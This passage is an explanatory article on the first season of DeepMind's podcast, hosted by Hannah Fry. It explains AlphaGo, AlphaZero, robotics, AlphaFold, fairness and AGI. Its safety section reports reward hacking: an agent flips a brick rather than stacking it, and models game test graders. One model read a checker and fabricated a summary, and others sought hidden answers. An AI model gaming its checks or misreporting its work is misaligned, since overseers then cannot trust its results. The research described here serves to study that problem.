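# Hannah Fry and the first season of DeepMind: The Podcast (2019)

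## What was the first season, and how was it made?

*DeepMind: The Podcast* is an audio series about artificial intelligence (AI) research. The London laboratory DeepMind commissioned it, and the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry presents it. The first season came out in August and September 2019 and has eight episodes, which last about four hours in total. The season begins with the links between AI and brain science, goes on to games, robots, practical uses and ethics, and ends with an interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

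Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. By 2019 the public knew it best for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In the transcript of the podcast's last episode, *Demis Hassabis*, Fry says that technology start-ups normally have customers and products, whereas DeepMind is more like a research facility, and Hassabis agrees.

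Fry worked at University College London, where she had completed a doctorate in fluid dynamics in 2011 and then joined a centre that uses mathematical and spatial methods to study cities. She had also presented several BBC television documentaries and had co-presented the Radio 4 science series *Curious Cases* since 2016. Her book *Hello World* (2018) is about how algorithms affect people in hospitals, courtrooms, cars and elsewhere. In it she argues that algorithms carry the biases of their design and data, and she warns against relying on them without human judgement. So DeepMind chose a presenter who had already published her reservations about this kind of technology, and it put *Hello World* on the reading list for the episode on ethics.

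### The commission

DeepMind announced the series on 16 August 2019 in *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, a post by two of its staff (Fildes and Christie, 2019). They trace the idea to questions people kept asking DeepMind at science festivals, talks and workshops about what AI is, what it can do, whether it is safe, and how to get involved. The company could not meet everyone who wanted to ask, and a podcast would reach more of them. Fildes and Christie also liked the form because it leaves room for nuance and lets an audience hear researchers directly.

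Fildes and Christie write that good podcasts about AI already existed, but many served the technical community, so DeepMind aimed its own "squarely at people who might be curious about AI" and who might have no technical background. The makers therefore wanted stories that were accessible and, they hoped, entertaining. This is why the season retells the AlphaGo match, even though some listeners would know it already. Fildes and Christie say the team worked to add something new to such familiar stories.

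The first season started from the question of what AI researchers do all day. Its makers saw that people talked a great deal about the possible results of AI research, good and bad, and "surprisingly little about how AI research is done". Fry and DeepMind then spent twelve months choosing topics together. Most of the guests were DeepMind's own staff, and many of the people they recorded had never spoken to the public about their work.

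Fry did more than read a finished script. Fildes and Christie describe choosing the topics as joint work, and at the end of the season Fry mentions the twelve months she has spent "hanging around here". The launch post does not cover who had the final say on topics, guests or edits, so it is less clear how the two sides divided the decisions.

DeepMind presented the season, its first podcast, as an experiment. Fildes and Christie said they did not know whether there would be more, and they asked listeners to send criticism, questions and names of people they wanted to hear from. Each episode came with a reading list that drew on other organisations. The list for the first episode, in DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), has nine entries, only one of them from DeepMind's own blog. The others include an online course, a Royal Society introduction to machine learning and a *Nature* piece about birds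 that plan their breakfast the evening before.

The company's later descriptions of the season mostly keep to the original aims. When the second season began, Fildes, Yousif and colleagues (2022), in *DeepMind*, wrote that the first had aimed to answer common questions and give an inside look at research in a laboratory like theirs. The company, called Google DeepMind since a merger in 2023, still thanks "everyone who asked the questions that inspired us to make this podcast". But the intended audience has widened. The text beside the trailer from DeepMind (2019) is now addressed to both beginners and experienced researchers. That line is in a paragraph that also mentions the season's award nominations, so DeepMind must have added it after the release, and the launch post is a better guide to what the makers originally planned.

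### Production and sound

An outside company, Whistledown, produced the season. David Prest was the editor, Louisa Field the senior producer, and Amy Racs and Dan Hardoon the producers. The credits end with "Commissioned by DeepMind", so this is a company-commissioned podcast, meaning one paid for by the organisation it is about. Whistledown's *DeepMind*, its page on the series, lists the client as Google, DeepMind's owner. Jonathan Fildes, co-author of the launch post, probably commissioned the season for DeepMind. The Webby Awards' *DeepMind*, an entry for a later internet prize, lists him as commissioner and executive producer, but it also includes people who joined for the second season, so it is weaker evidence for 2019 than the original credits.

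Much of the season takes place inside DeepMind's offices. In the fourth episode, according to the show notes in DeepMind's *AI, Robot* (2019), Fry visits the robotics laboratory, where robot arms are learning to pick up plastic bricks. In the seventh, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the director of research, shows her round the headquarters. She also plays the video game StarCraft II in the third episode with a researcher who used to compete at it professionally.

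The episodes are edited programmes rather than plain recordings of conversations, as the transcript of the last one shows. Fry opens it with a scripted introduction and a short biography of Hassabis. The interview then runs in stretches, some of them linked by her narration. A station-style announcement of the title comes halfway through, and Fry closes with her own reflections, a last passage from Hassabis and the credits. BBC radio documentaries are often structured the same way. In this format, Fry both asks the questions and later tells the listener what to make of the answers.

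Lucinda Mason-Brown made binaural recordings for the series. A binaural recording uses two microphones placed about as far apart as a person's ears, often in a model of a head. Listeners wearing headphones hear a voice or a machine as coming from the left, the right or behind, which suits a programme that walks them through laboratories.

Eleni Shaw composed the music "with help from Sander Dieleman and WaveNet", according to the credits. Dieleman is a DeepMind researcher, and WaveNet is a DeepMind program that generates sound. WaveNet is mainly a speech system. The show notes for a 2022 episode, reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Google DeepMind*, describe it as the voice synthesiser behind the Google Assistant. But it works on raw audio, so it can also learn from recordings of instruments. It is unclear from the credits how much of the score WaveNet generated.

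### The eight episodes

DeepMind released half the season at once. In the podcast's feed, the list from which listening apps fetch new episodes, the first four are all dated 20 August 2019, and *AI and Neuroscience* and *Go to Zero* have the same release time, 9.30 in the morning. The other four followed weekly, on Tuesdays. DeepMind's website gives slightly earlier dates for the early episodes, such as 17 August for the first. The dates below come from the feed, which covers all eight episodes consistently. The episode lengths come from My Podcast Data, a third-party copy of the feed, and the subjects come from DeepMind's show notes and a published review.

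| No. | Title | Date (2019) | Length (min:sec) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI and Neuroscience: The virtuous circle | 20 August | 34:02 | What brain science and AI research can learn from each other |
| 2 | Go to Zero | 20 August | 25:40 | AlphaGo, and its successor AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) |
| 3 | Life is like a game | 20 August | 26:52 | Video games as tests for AI: StarCraft II and Capture the Flag |
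| 4 | AI, Robot | 20 August | 32:33 | Robot arms that learn simple tasks; safe use of AI in the physical world |
| 5 | Out of the lab | 27 August | 31:22 | Eye disease, the shapes of proteins, energy use in data centres |
| 6 | AI for everyone | 3 September | 29:22 | Ethics: misuse, bias and fairness |
| 7 | Towards the future | 10 September | 26:09 | The search for a general-purpose learning system; a tour of DeepMind |
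| 8 | Demis Hassabis: The interview | 17 September | 36:58 | Hassabis's career, ambitions and worries |

DeepMind billed the last episode as a "special extended" one, although it runs only three minutes longer than the first. Four episodes about how researchers build and test learning systems come before one on practical uses and one on ethics, which fits the decision to start from the researchers' daily work. The robotics episode, released in the first day's batch, also discusses safety.

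### The basic terms

A few technical ideas recur throughout the season, and one example introduces most of them. Vanessa Rivera-Quinones, in her review for the American Mathematical Society, *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), picks out a passage about Space Invaders in the first episode. In this 1970s arcade game, which Atari brought to its home console, the player slides a gun along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play such games without prior knowledge of their rules.

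The program is an agent, an AI system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. It observes the pixels on the screen and acts by moving a joystick and pressing a fire button. Its makers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to get as much of a numerical reward for good results as possible. In Space Invaders, the reward comes from the points the agent scores.

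Inside the agent is a neural network, a program of many adjustable numerical connections that improves through training on examples or experience. This one takes in the pixels and puts out a number for each available action, an estimate of the points that will follow if the agent takes that action now. At the start the estimates are worthless and the agent flails about. Training improves them step by step. Suppose, with invented figures, that on a certain screen the network's estimate for firing is 12 points. The agent fires, hits an alien and gains 10. On the new screen the network's best estimate for what comes next is 8. Firing now looks to have been worth about 10 + 8 = 18 points, so the training procedure adjusts the connections a little, to bring the estimate for firing on screens like the first one up from 12 towards 18. (The actual method counts later points for slightly less than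 immediate ones.)

After a very large number of such corrections, many based on stored moments from earlier games, the estimates become good enough that an agent can play well by mostly picking the action with the highest estimate. It has learned which actions tend to bring points without being told that aliens are dangerous or that the purpose of the game is to shoot them.

DeepMind cared about Atari games partly because the same code could learn a different game if it was retrained from scratch. The company's long-term goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hassabis tells Fry that the term has no agreed definition, but he describes human-level AGI as a system that can do almost the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, at least as well as they do. An agent that has mastered Space Invaders is far from that, because it cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, and its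 skill at one game does not by itself make it good at another.

AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid causing harm. In the arcade game Space Invaders, points are the whole purpose, so an agent that collects as many as possible is doing what its makers want. This is harder to ensure outside games, because someone has to write the reward and may leave out something that matters. If engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, the robot can earn the reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the lens.

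## What did the episodes explain about how AI research works?

Of the eight episodes, the first five and the seventh are mainly about research. DeepMind's show notes and Rivera-Quinones's review describe the guests and themes of these episodes but aren't full transcripts, so the details of how each system works come mostly from the research papers.

### Memory replay and the brain

In the first episode, Fry meets Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, neuroscience research director Matt Botvinick, and research scientists Jess Hamrick and Greg Wayne. They discuss what AI researchers can learn from brains, with memory as one of their main examples. According to Rivera-Quinones's American Mathematical Society (AMS) review, Botvinick explains that human brains seem to learn by replaying memories, and that AI researchers use a very similar idea.

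Some of the evidence comes from rats, as Hassabis, Christopher Summerfield and Botvinick describe in *AI and Neuroscience*, a 2017 DeepMind post on the episode's reading list. When a rat runs through a maze, "place cells" in its brain fire in sequence. While the rat rests afterwards, the cells fire in the same order again, as if it were going over the route in its head. If experimenters disrupt this replay, the rat does worse at the task later.

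The Atari-playing agent does something similar. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how it records each step: what was on the screen, what the agent did, how the score changed and what was on the screen next. Its memory holds the million most recent frames. At each step, the program draws 32 records at random and uses them to correct the network's estimates of future points.

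Random draws help because successive frames of a game are almost identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps repeating nearly the same lesson. They also prevent a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen and trains on little else, which can leave it stuck with a poor strategy. Drawing on older records keeps the rest of the screen in the training, and each record can be used for many corrections instead of one. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven Atari games, and their system beat all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three.

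The likeness to the rat is fairly loose. The rat's cells replay a run in order, whereas the agent draws single moments at random to break up the order. Mnih and colleagues also give statistical reasons for the method and take it from earlier machine-learning work. It has since become a standard tool. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) refined it by favouring some memories over others instead of drawing uniformly at random, and the new agent did better on 41 of 49 Atari games.

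In the last episode, in DeepMind's transcript, Hassabis tells Fry that the company uses neuroscience in two ways. One is inspiration for new algorithms. His own doctoral research found that the hippocampus, a part of the brain known to be critical for memory, is also necessary for vivid imagination, and DeepMind has since tried to build both abilities into its systems. The other is what he calls validation, which means evidence that an approach can work. He says that reinforcement learning came from engineering, and that scientists then discovered in the 1990s that the brain uses a form of it. (The 2017 post traces the idea further back, to psychologists' theories of animal learning, which may be why the first episode compares training an agent with training a dog.)

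Hassabis thinks validation helps a laboratory decide where to put its effort. New methods rarely work the first time, but if the brain uses one, he thinks it is worth pushing harder. This is a good reason to persist with a general idea, but much weaker evidence that a particular program will work or that anyone can afford the data and computing it needs. Hassabis accepts part of this, since he rejects copying the brain neuron by neuron on the grounds that computers and brains have different strengths. The first episode's comparison of brains to birds' wings probably makes the same point, since aircraft rely on the same physics as birds but do not flap their wings.

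### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, is Fry's main guide in the second episode. Hassabis and Botvinick return, joined by the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the women's international master Natasha Regan, who co-wrote *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's chess. AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player in October 2015, when it defeated the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. DeepMind's notes for the episode wrongly describe its 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, as the first.

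The best-known moment of the Lee match is move 37 of the second game. Commentators almost unanimously said that no human would play it, and DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human doing so at about 1 in 10,000, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026). Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply, lost the game and called AlphaGo creative. Silver agrees, and DeepMind quotes his reason: "Creativity takes us out of our expected patterns of behaviour." Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, takes a view closer to that of another DeepMind engineer, who called AlphaGo a very simple program. These views are compatible because a simple procedure can produce a surprising move, and Silver's definition of creativity requires little more than surprise.

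AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by self-play, which means training on games against copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop:

1. **Search.** Before each move the program tries out many possible continuations. A neural network guides it with two outputs: a probability for each legal move, and a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The search favours moves that the network rates highly, but also moves that it has seldom tried.
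2. **Play.** The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited it. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Learn.** The game ends in −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its forecasts move closer to the actual result and its move probabilities move closer to the search's preferences.
4. **Repeat.** The adjusted network guides the next games.

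For each position, the procedure adjusts the network to minimise (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast. The sum runs over the possible moves, where π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. (A further small term keeps the network's connections from growing too large.) Suppose, with invented figures, that the network forecasts 0.2 and gives one move a probability of 10 per cent, the search gives that move 60 per cent, and the player wins (z = 1). The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training raises the forecast towards 1 and the move's probability towards 60 per cent.

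The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network produces on its own. Training the network to match this slightly stronger play improves it, which in turn improves the next search.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the practice games. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at picking out which moves to explore. It also won 90 of 100 games of shogi against the champion program Elmo, and 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero. During its chess training, it found and often played the twelve most common human openings without training on any human games.

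*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. It was general only in a narrow sense, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of three games, and in all three both players see the whole board and the program knows the rules exactly. DeepMind later removed one of these limits with MuZero, which learns without being told the rules. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) says all modern chess engines are based on AlphaZero, which is true at least in the sense that they now use neural networks to judge positions.

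### StarCraft II and Capture the Flag

The third episode covers games without those conveniences. One is StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map. Oriol Vinyals, a former competitive player who leads DeepMind's work on the game, explains it to Fry. The other guests are Silver, Kavukcuoglu and the research scientists Max Jaderberg and Raia Hadsell.

StarCraft players see only the parts of the map near their own units and have to guess the rest, whereas Go players see every stone, have time to think and choose from at most a few hundred points on the board. Both sides in StarCraft act at once, and play can demand as many as 800 clicks a minute, according to DeepMind's *Life is like a game* (2019). Each action also combines several choices, such as which units to command, what they should do and where. These differences make AlphaZero's kind of search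 hard to use, because a program cannot quickly simulate what will happen next when it does not know what the opponent has.

DeepMind's program AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games, then improved by playing against many versions of itself. It beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by five games to nil in matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019. MaNa then won a live game against a version that had to move its view around the map as a human does, so part of AlphaStar's earlier advantage may have come from seeing more at once. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in August 2019, the month the episode came out.

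Jaderberg researched teamwork. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and bring it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only its own view of the game and the points on the scoreboard. It could not message its teammates, and the map changed every game.

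An agent takes thousands of actions in a five-minute game, so a win or loss at the end gives it very little to learn from. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore trained 30 agents together and gave each its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Each agent learned to collect these rewards through reinforcement learning. A slower process, modelled on evolution, replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, so rewards that helped a team win spread through the group. A simpler agent trained only on the final result learned nothing.

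The agents won more often than strong human players. On unfamiliar maps, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice against one pair of agents, two professional games testers who could talk to each other still won only 25 per cent of their games. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for humans, and shot more accurately. But the agents still won more often than people when the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level.

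There is good evidence that the agents cooperated within the game. They learned to defend their base and, for part of their training, to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag. One unit in an agent's network was active only when its teammate held the flag. Agents also played well alongside humans they had never met. But teammates shared the same goal, so the experiment did not test cooperation between players whose interests partly conflict, which is often the harder problem outside games. DeepMind has continued to train agents in games. In the 2024 podcast episode *Gaming, Goats & General Intelligence*, Fry discusses SIMA, an agent designed to follow instructions in many virtual worlds.

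### Robot arms

In the fourth episode, Fry visits the robotics laboratory and returns to a question from the first episode about why the things people find simplest are often the hardest for machines. The example is the robot arms, which work with plastic bricks and have to learn from scratch. Her guests include Hadsell and the software engineer Jackie Kay.

An Atari agent that presses buttons at random will soon hit an alien and score, but a robot arm that moves its joints at random will almost never grip a brick and lift it. If the arm earns a reward only for lifting the brick, which engineers call a sparse reward, it can move for hours without any sign that one movement was better than another. Engineers could add points for every small step towards the brick, but *What, not how* (2020) argues that a sparse reward is easy to define and does not push the robot towards a poor way of doing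 the task.

DeepMind's answer, described in *Learning by Playing* (2018), draws on the way children play. The robot gets simple extra goals based on its own senses, such as registering a touch in its fingers or making an object move. A part of the program called the scheduler chooses which goal to pursue next. While practising these goals, the robot sometimes grasps or stacks objects and so finds the reward for its main task. It can also use its experience from pursuing one goal to learn about the others. Simulated robots learned to stack objects and tidy a table this way, and the method was efficient enough for a real robot to learn from scratch.

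Real robots cannot run faster than real time, as a computer game can, and they can break. *A Concise Introduction to Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2022) describes how a robot's early attempts caused violent, abrupt movements and emergency stops, which engineers can reduce by limiting its speed at first. Fry returned to the subject in the second-season episode *Let's get physical*, where Hadsell and others talk about training robots at home during lockdown and about robot football. The Google DeepMind website now lists Gemini Robotics, a version of the company's general-purpose AI model Gemini for robots.

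### Eye scans, proteins and cooling

In the fifth episode, Fry asks whether the research is useful outside the laboratory. She talks to Pearse Keane, a consultant ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and to two DeepMind managers, Sandy Nelson from its science programme and Sims Witherspoon. DeepMind's *Out of the lab* (2019) describes systems that "could be used" to save sight, explain biology and cut energy use, though they were at very different stages in 2019.

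Keane faced a growing number of patients. Age-related macular degeneration, a common disease of the retina, can destroy sight, so doctors need to find urgent cases quickly. They use optical coherence tomography (OCT), which builds a three-dimensional picture of the back of the eye from reflected light. In DeepMind's system, one neural network turned the scan into a map of tissues and signs of disease, and another used the map to recommend how urgently the patient needed to see a specialist. A doctor could inspect the map to see the basis for the recommendation. In DeepMind's *Out of the lab (incl. AlphaFold)*, Keane calls the results "jaw-dropping" and says the algorithm matched leading Moorfields experts at sorting scans by urgency. He worked on the project, and good results on stored scans do not show that patients do better in a busy clinic. When the episode came out, the system was still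 a research result and not part of routine care.

Nelson's subject is proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions in living cells. A protein is a chain of smaller units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Rivera-Quinones says a protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways. A chain of 300 units with ten possible positions each would produce that figure, and no computer could check so many shapes one by one. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of units in the folded protein, then looked for a shape that fitted those distances. AlphaZero also used a trained network to make an impossibly large search manageable.

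AlphaFold had the greatest success of the three. A much more accurate version followed in 2020, biologists around the world now use its predictions, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already measured in the laboratory, and predicting a protein's structure involves no opponent. *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, by the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), is therefore misleading in presenting AlphaFold as an extension of AlphaGo's self-play.

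Witherspoon's example, cooling data centres, was the only one already in everyday use. The computers in a data centre give off heat, and operators have to set many pumps, fans and other cooling equipment whose effects depend on one another and on the weather. DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how different settings would affect energy use. At first the system recommended settings to staff at Google's data centres, and by 2018 it was controlling the cooling at some of them directly, within safety limits. Rivera-Quinones writes in a review that data centres use 3 per cent of the world's energy. That is too high for 2019, when common estimates were about 1 per cent of the world's electricity, which is only part of its energy use.

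### One system for many problems

All of these systems were specialised. In the seventh episode, Kavukcuoglu describes the search for a more general system and gives a tour of the headquarters and the company's different lines of research. Hassabis, Hadsell, the research scientist Murray Shanahan and Trevor Back, a product manager for science research, also take part. DeepMind's *Towards the future* (2019) describes the aim as a general-purpose system that can learn to solve a wide range of problems without being taught how.

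People carry over much more from one task to the next than DeepMind's game-playing programs did, since a new copy had to be trained for each game. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick point out in their 2017 post that someone who can drive one car can usually drive another. Such transfer is difficult for neural networks, partly because training on a new task changes the connections that the old task relied on. The post describes one remedy, the progressive network, which can use what it learned in one video game to learn another. The same design transferred skills from a simulated robot arm to a real one and greatly shortened the training.

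Developers built most of the general-purpose systems that followed differently. They train Gemini and its competitors first on vast amounts of human writing and other material, and later with reinforcement learning. A single model can then write, program and answer questions about pictures. The season includes little about this approach, although researchers elsewhere were already pursuing it in 2019. Wayne, a guest in the first episode, returned in December 2024 to show Fry Project Astra, a prototype assistant that can understand its user's surroundings.

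Silver still thinks learning from people has limits. In a 2025 episode that Google DeepMind titled *Is Human Data Enough?*, he contrasts the present "era of human data" with an "era of experience", in which systems would learn mostly from their own actions, and he uses AlphaZero as his example. But AlphaZero had exact rules and an unambiguous score, and most problems outside games have neither. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. In August 2026 he became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to concentrate on AGI, according to ENIKOS's *Google* (2026).

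## What did the season say about safety, ethics and AGI?

The season first discusses safety in its fourth episode, which also features robot arms. Fry's guests include three people who had thought about safety at length: Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, and Murray Shanahan, who had advised the makers of *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a humanoid robot.

### Rewards that go wrong

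Krakovna and Leike studied systems that earn their reward in a way their designers did not want, a problem known as specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that Leike co-wrote eight months after the episode, gives an example with toy bricks. Researchers wanted an agent to put a red brick on top of a blue one. Stacking would raise the red brick's bottom face one brick's height off the table, so they rewarded the agent for the height of that face, measured when the arm was not touching the brick. The agent instead flipped the red brick upside down, which raised its bottom face without any stacking.

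The learning method had worked, and the mistake was in the reward. A better reward would also have required the brick to be the right way up and lined up with the blue brick. Extra rewards for partial progress can go wrong too. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent got points for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

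In a later interview, Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike compares the circling boat with AlphaGo's move 37. In both cases a program did something that a person would not have done. The surprise was welcome in Go because winning was exactly what the designers wanted, whereas the boat's points were a poor substitute for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues conclude from the same comparison that a strong learning method might find loopholes that a weak one may miss in a badly written reward, so the wording of the goal matters more as the methods improve.

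They also describe a harder version of the problem, reward tampering, in which a system changes the thing that measures its success. Suppose engineers reward a navigation app for satisfying its users. It could earn a high reward by giving good directions, or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

### Learning from human preferences

One possible remedy is to learn the reward from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. The episode's reading list links to Leike, Martic and Legg's *Learning through human feedback* (2017) and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which both describe a joint project by DeepMind and OpenAI, another AI laboratory. In their method, an agent acts in a game or simulation while a person periodically compares two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one closer to the goal. At the same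 time, a second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward.

The technical paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), turns people's choices between two clips into rewards with a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If the predicted rewards over the two clips add up to A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). For example, totals of 2 and 1 would give a probability of about 73 per cent. When the person picks the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. The paper also allows for a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

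The researchers used this to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and thought the resulting backflip looked less elegant. On eight standard simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. In Space Invaders, the agent often cleared the first level but never did as well as one trained on the real score, even when a program that knew the score made the comparisons.

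Leike defends the method by arguing that judging is easier than doing. He can tell whether a robot has done a backflip, though he could not do one himself. This is convincing for backflips, but it depends on the judge being able to see what happened. In one test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. People also have to keep giving feedback. When they stopped early in training on the tennis-like game Pong, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly without trying to win the point.

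Developers later used human preferences to train chatbots, and now also train models on tasks a computer can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Reward hacking has followed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. Every leading model tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one run, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It read the marking program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

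Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling models not to exploit the task reduced the rate substantially but did not eliminate it. Newer models have the same problem. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same test set-up. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment where they could not find the answer. Nearly every model still looked for it, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Krakovna and Leike's subject must have seemed academic to many listeners in 2019, but it has become an everyday problem for people who use these systems.

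DeepMind's description of the episode begins by telling listeners to forget what science fiction has told them about superintelligent, human-like robots, because "the reality is more prosaic". The reading list below it includes *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a page on the risks of AI from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Krakovna co-founded. The description and the list conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom's worry does not require a robot that looks or thinks like a person. He argues that a system far more capable than people, pursuing a goal that its makers got slightly wrong, could do enormous harm and resist correction. The flipped toy bricks are a low-stakes case of the same problem. They are evidence that goals are hard to write down, but not that anyone will build such a system or that it would resist being switched off.

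### Misuse, bias and fairness

The sixth episode moves from AI systems that don't do what their designers intended to people's own aims and choices. Fry's guests were Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics and society team; Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer; and the research scientists William Isaac and Silvia Chiappa. According to the AMS review, Harding warned that people could use AI in ways its makers did not intend, and that it could transform society for the worse as well as for the better. Ibrahim spoke about the responsibility of building technology that so many people can now use.

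Criminal justice is the main example in the review. Judges can treat similar cases differently, and an algorithm might make their decisions more consistent. But it learns from past records, which may reflect racial prejudice, so it could consistently repeat past injustices. Isaac pointed out that algorithms are not necessarily more objective than people.

Isaac and Chiappa also said that fairness is hard to define and measure. The reading list in DeepMind's *AI for everyone* (2019) links to the best-known case, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind the program replied that black and white defendants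 with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. A program labels some people "high risk". In each group, it labels 80 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it labels do reoffend.

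| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled, and will reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Labelled, but will not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of those who will not reoffend that get the label | 20% | 5% |

The label seems fair because it is equally reliable for both groups, but it also seems unfair because people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get it in group A as in group B. The program's designers could bring group A's figure down to 5 per cent by wrongly labelling only 25 of its members. If they still found the same 400 reoffenders, the label would then be right 94 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent in group B. They could keep both measures equal across the groups only by finding far fewer of the reoffenders in group A. When the underlying rates differ, better programming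 cannot remove every inequality of this kind unless it makes the predictions perfect, so someone has to decide which errors matter most.

The underlying rates may also be wrong. Courts usually know who was arrested again, not who committed another crime, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. This supports the episode's advice, as the review reports it, to question the data and involve more people in the decisions.

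### Hassabis on AGI

In the last episode, Fry asks Hassabis what AGI is and how he will know when he has built it. He calls the second question philosophical but offers some "key moments" to watch for. These would include an AI system making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, conversing naturally, and being able to learn abstract concepts. In 2019 he thought AI was "nowhere near" these abilities.

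AI has clearly passed the conversation signpost. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, language models play both the customer service agent and the customers. It is less clear whether AI has passed the Nobel signpost. Hassabis shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, but people chose that problem and designed the program specially for it. He had told Fry he was waiting for a system that "comes up with" a discovery and so shows some true creativity. Abstract concepts are the hardest to judge, because he did not say what a system would have to do with them. His move to Alphabet to concentrate on AGI suggests he does not think the work is finished.

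Fry then says that caution is needed, and Hassabis lists the technical questions of how to make sure such systems do exactly what people want, how to specify goals, and how to program in values. He mentions Bostrom and says that Legg leads a team on these problems. So he presents the difficulty from episode 4 as one that also applies to AGI, and he expects work on it to take another decade or two.

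### Bad actors, military work and publication

Fry's sharpest question is whether caution at DeepMind can achieve much if someone else can spoil things for everyone. Hassabis thinks there are ways to reduce the risk, including regulation, mathematical proofs about how to limit a system, and better tools for looking inside neural networks. DeepMind had a project to develop such tools, which it called virtual brain analytics and modelled on the scans that show which parts of a person's brain are active during a task.

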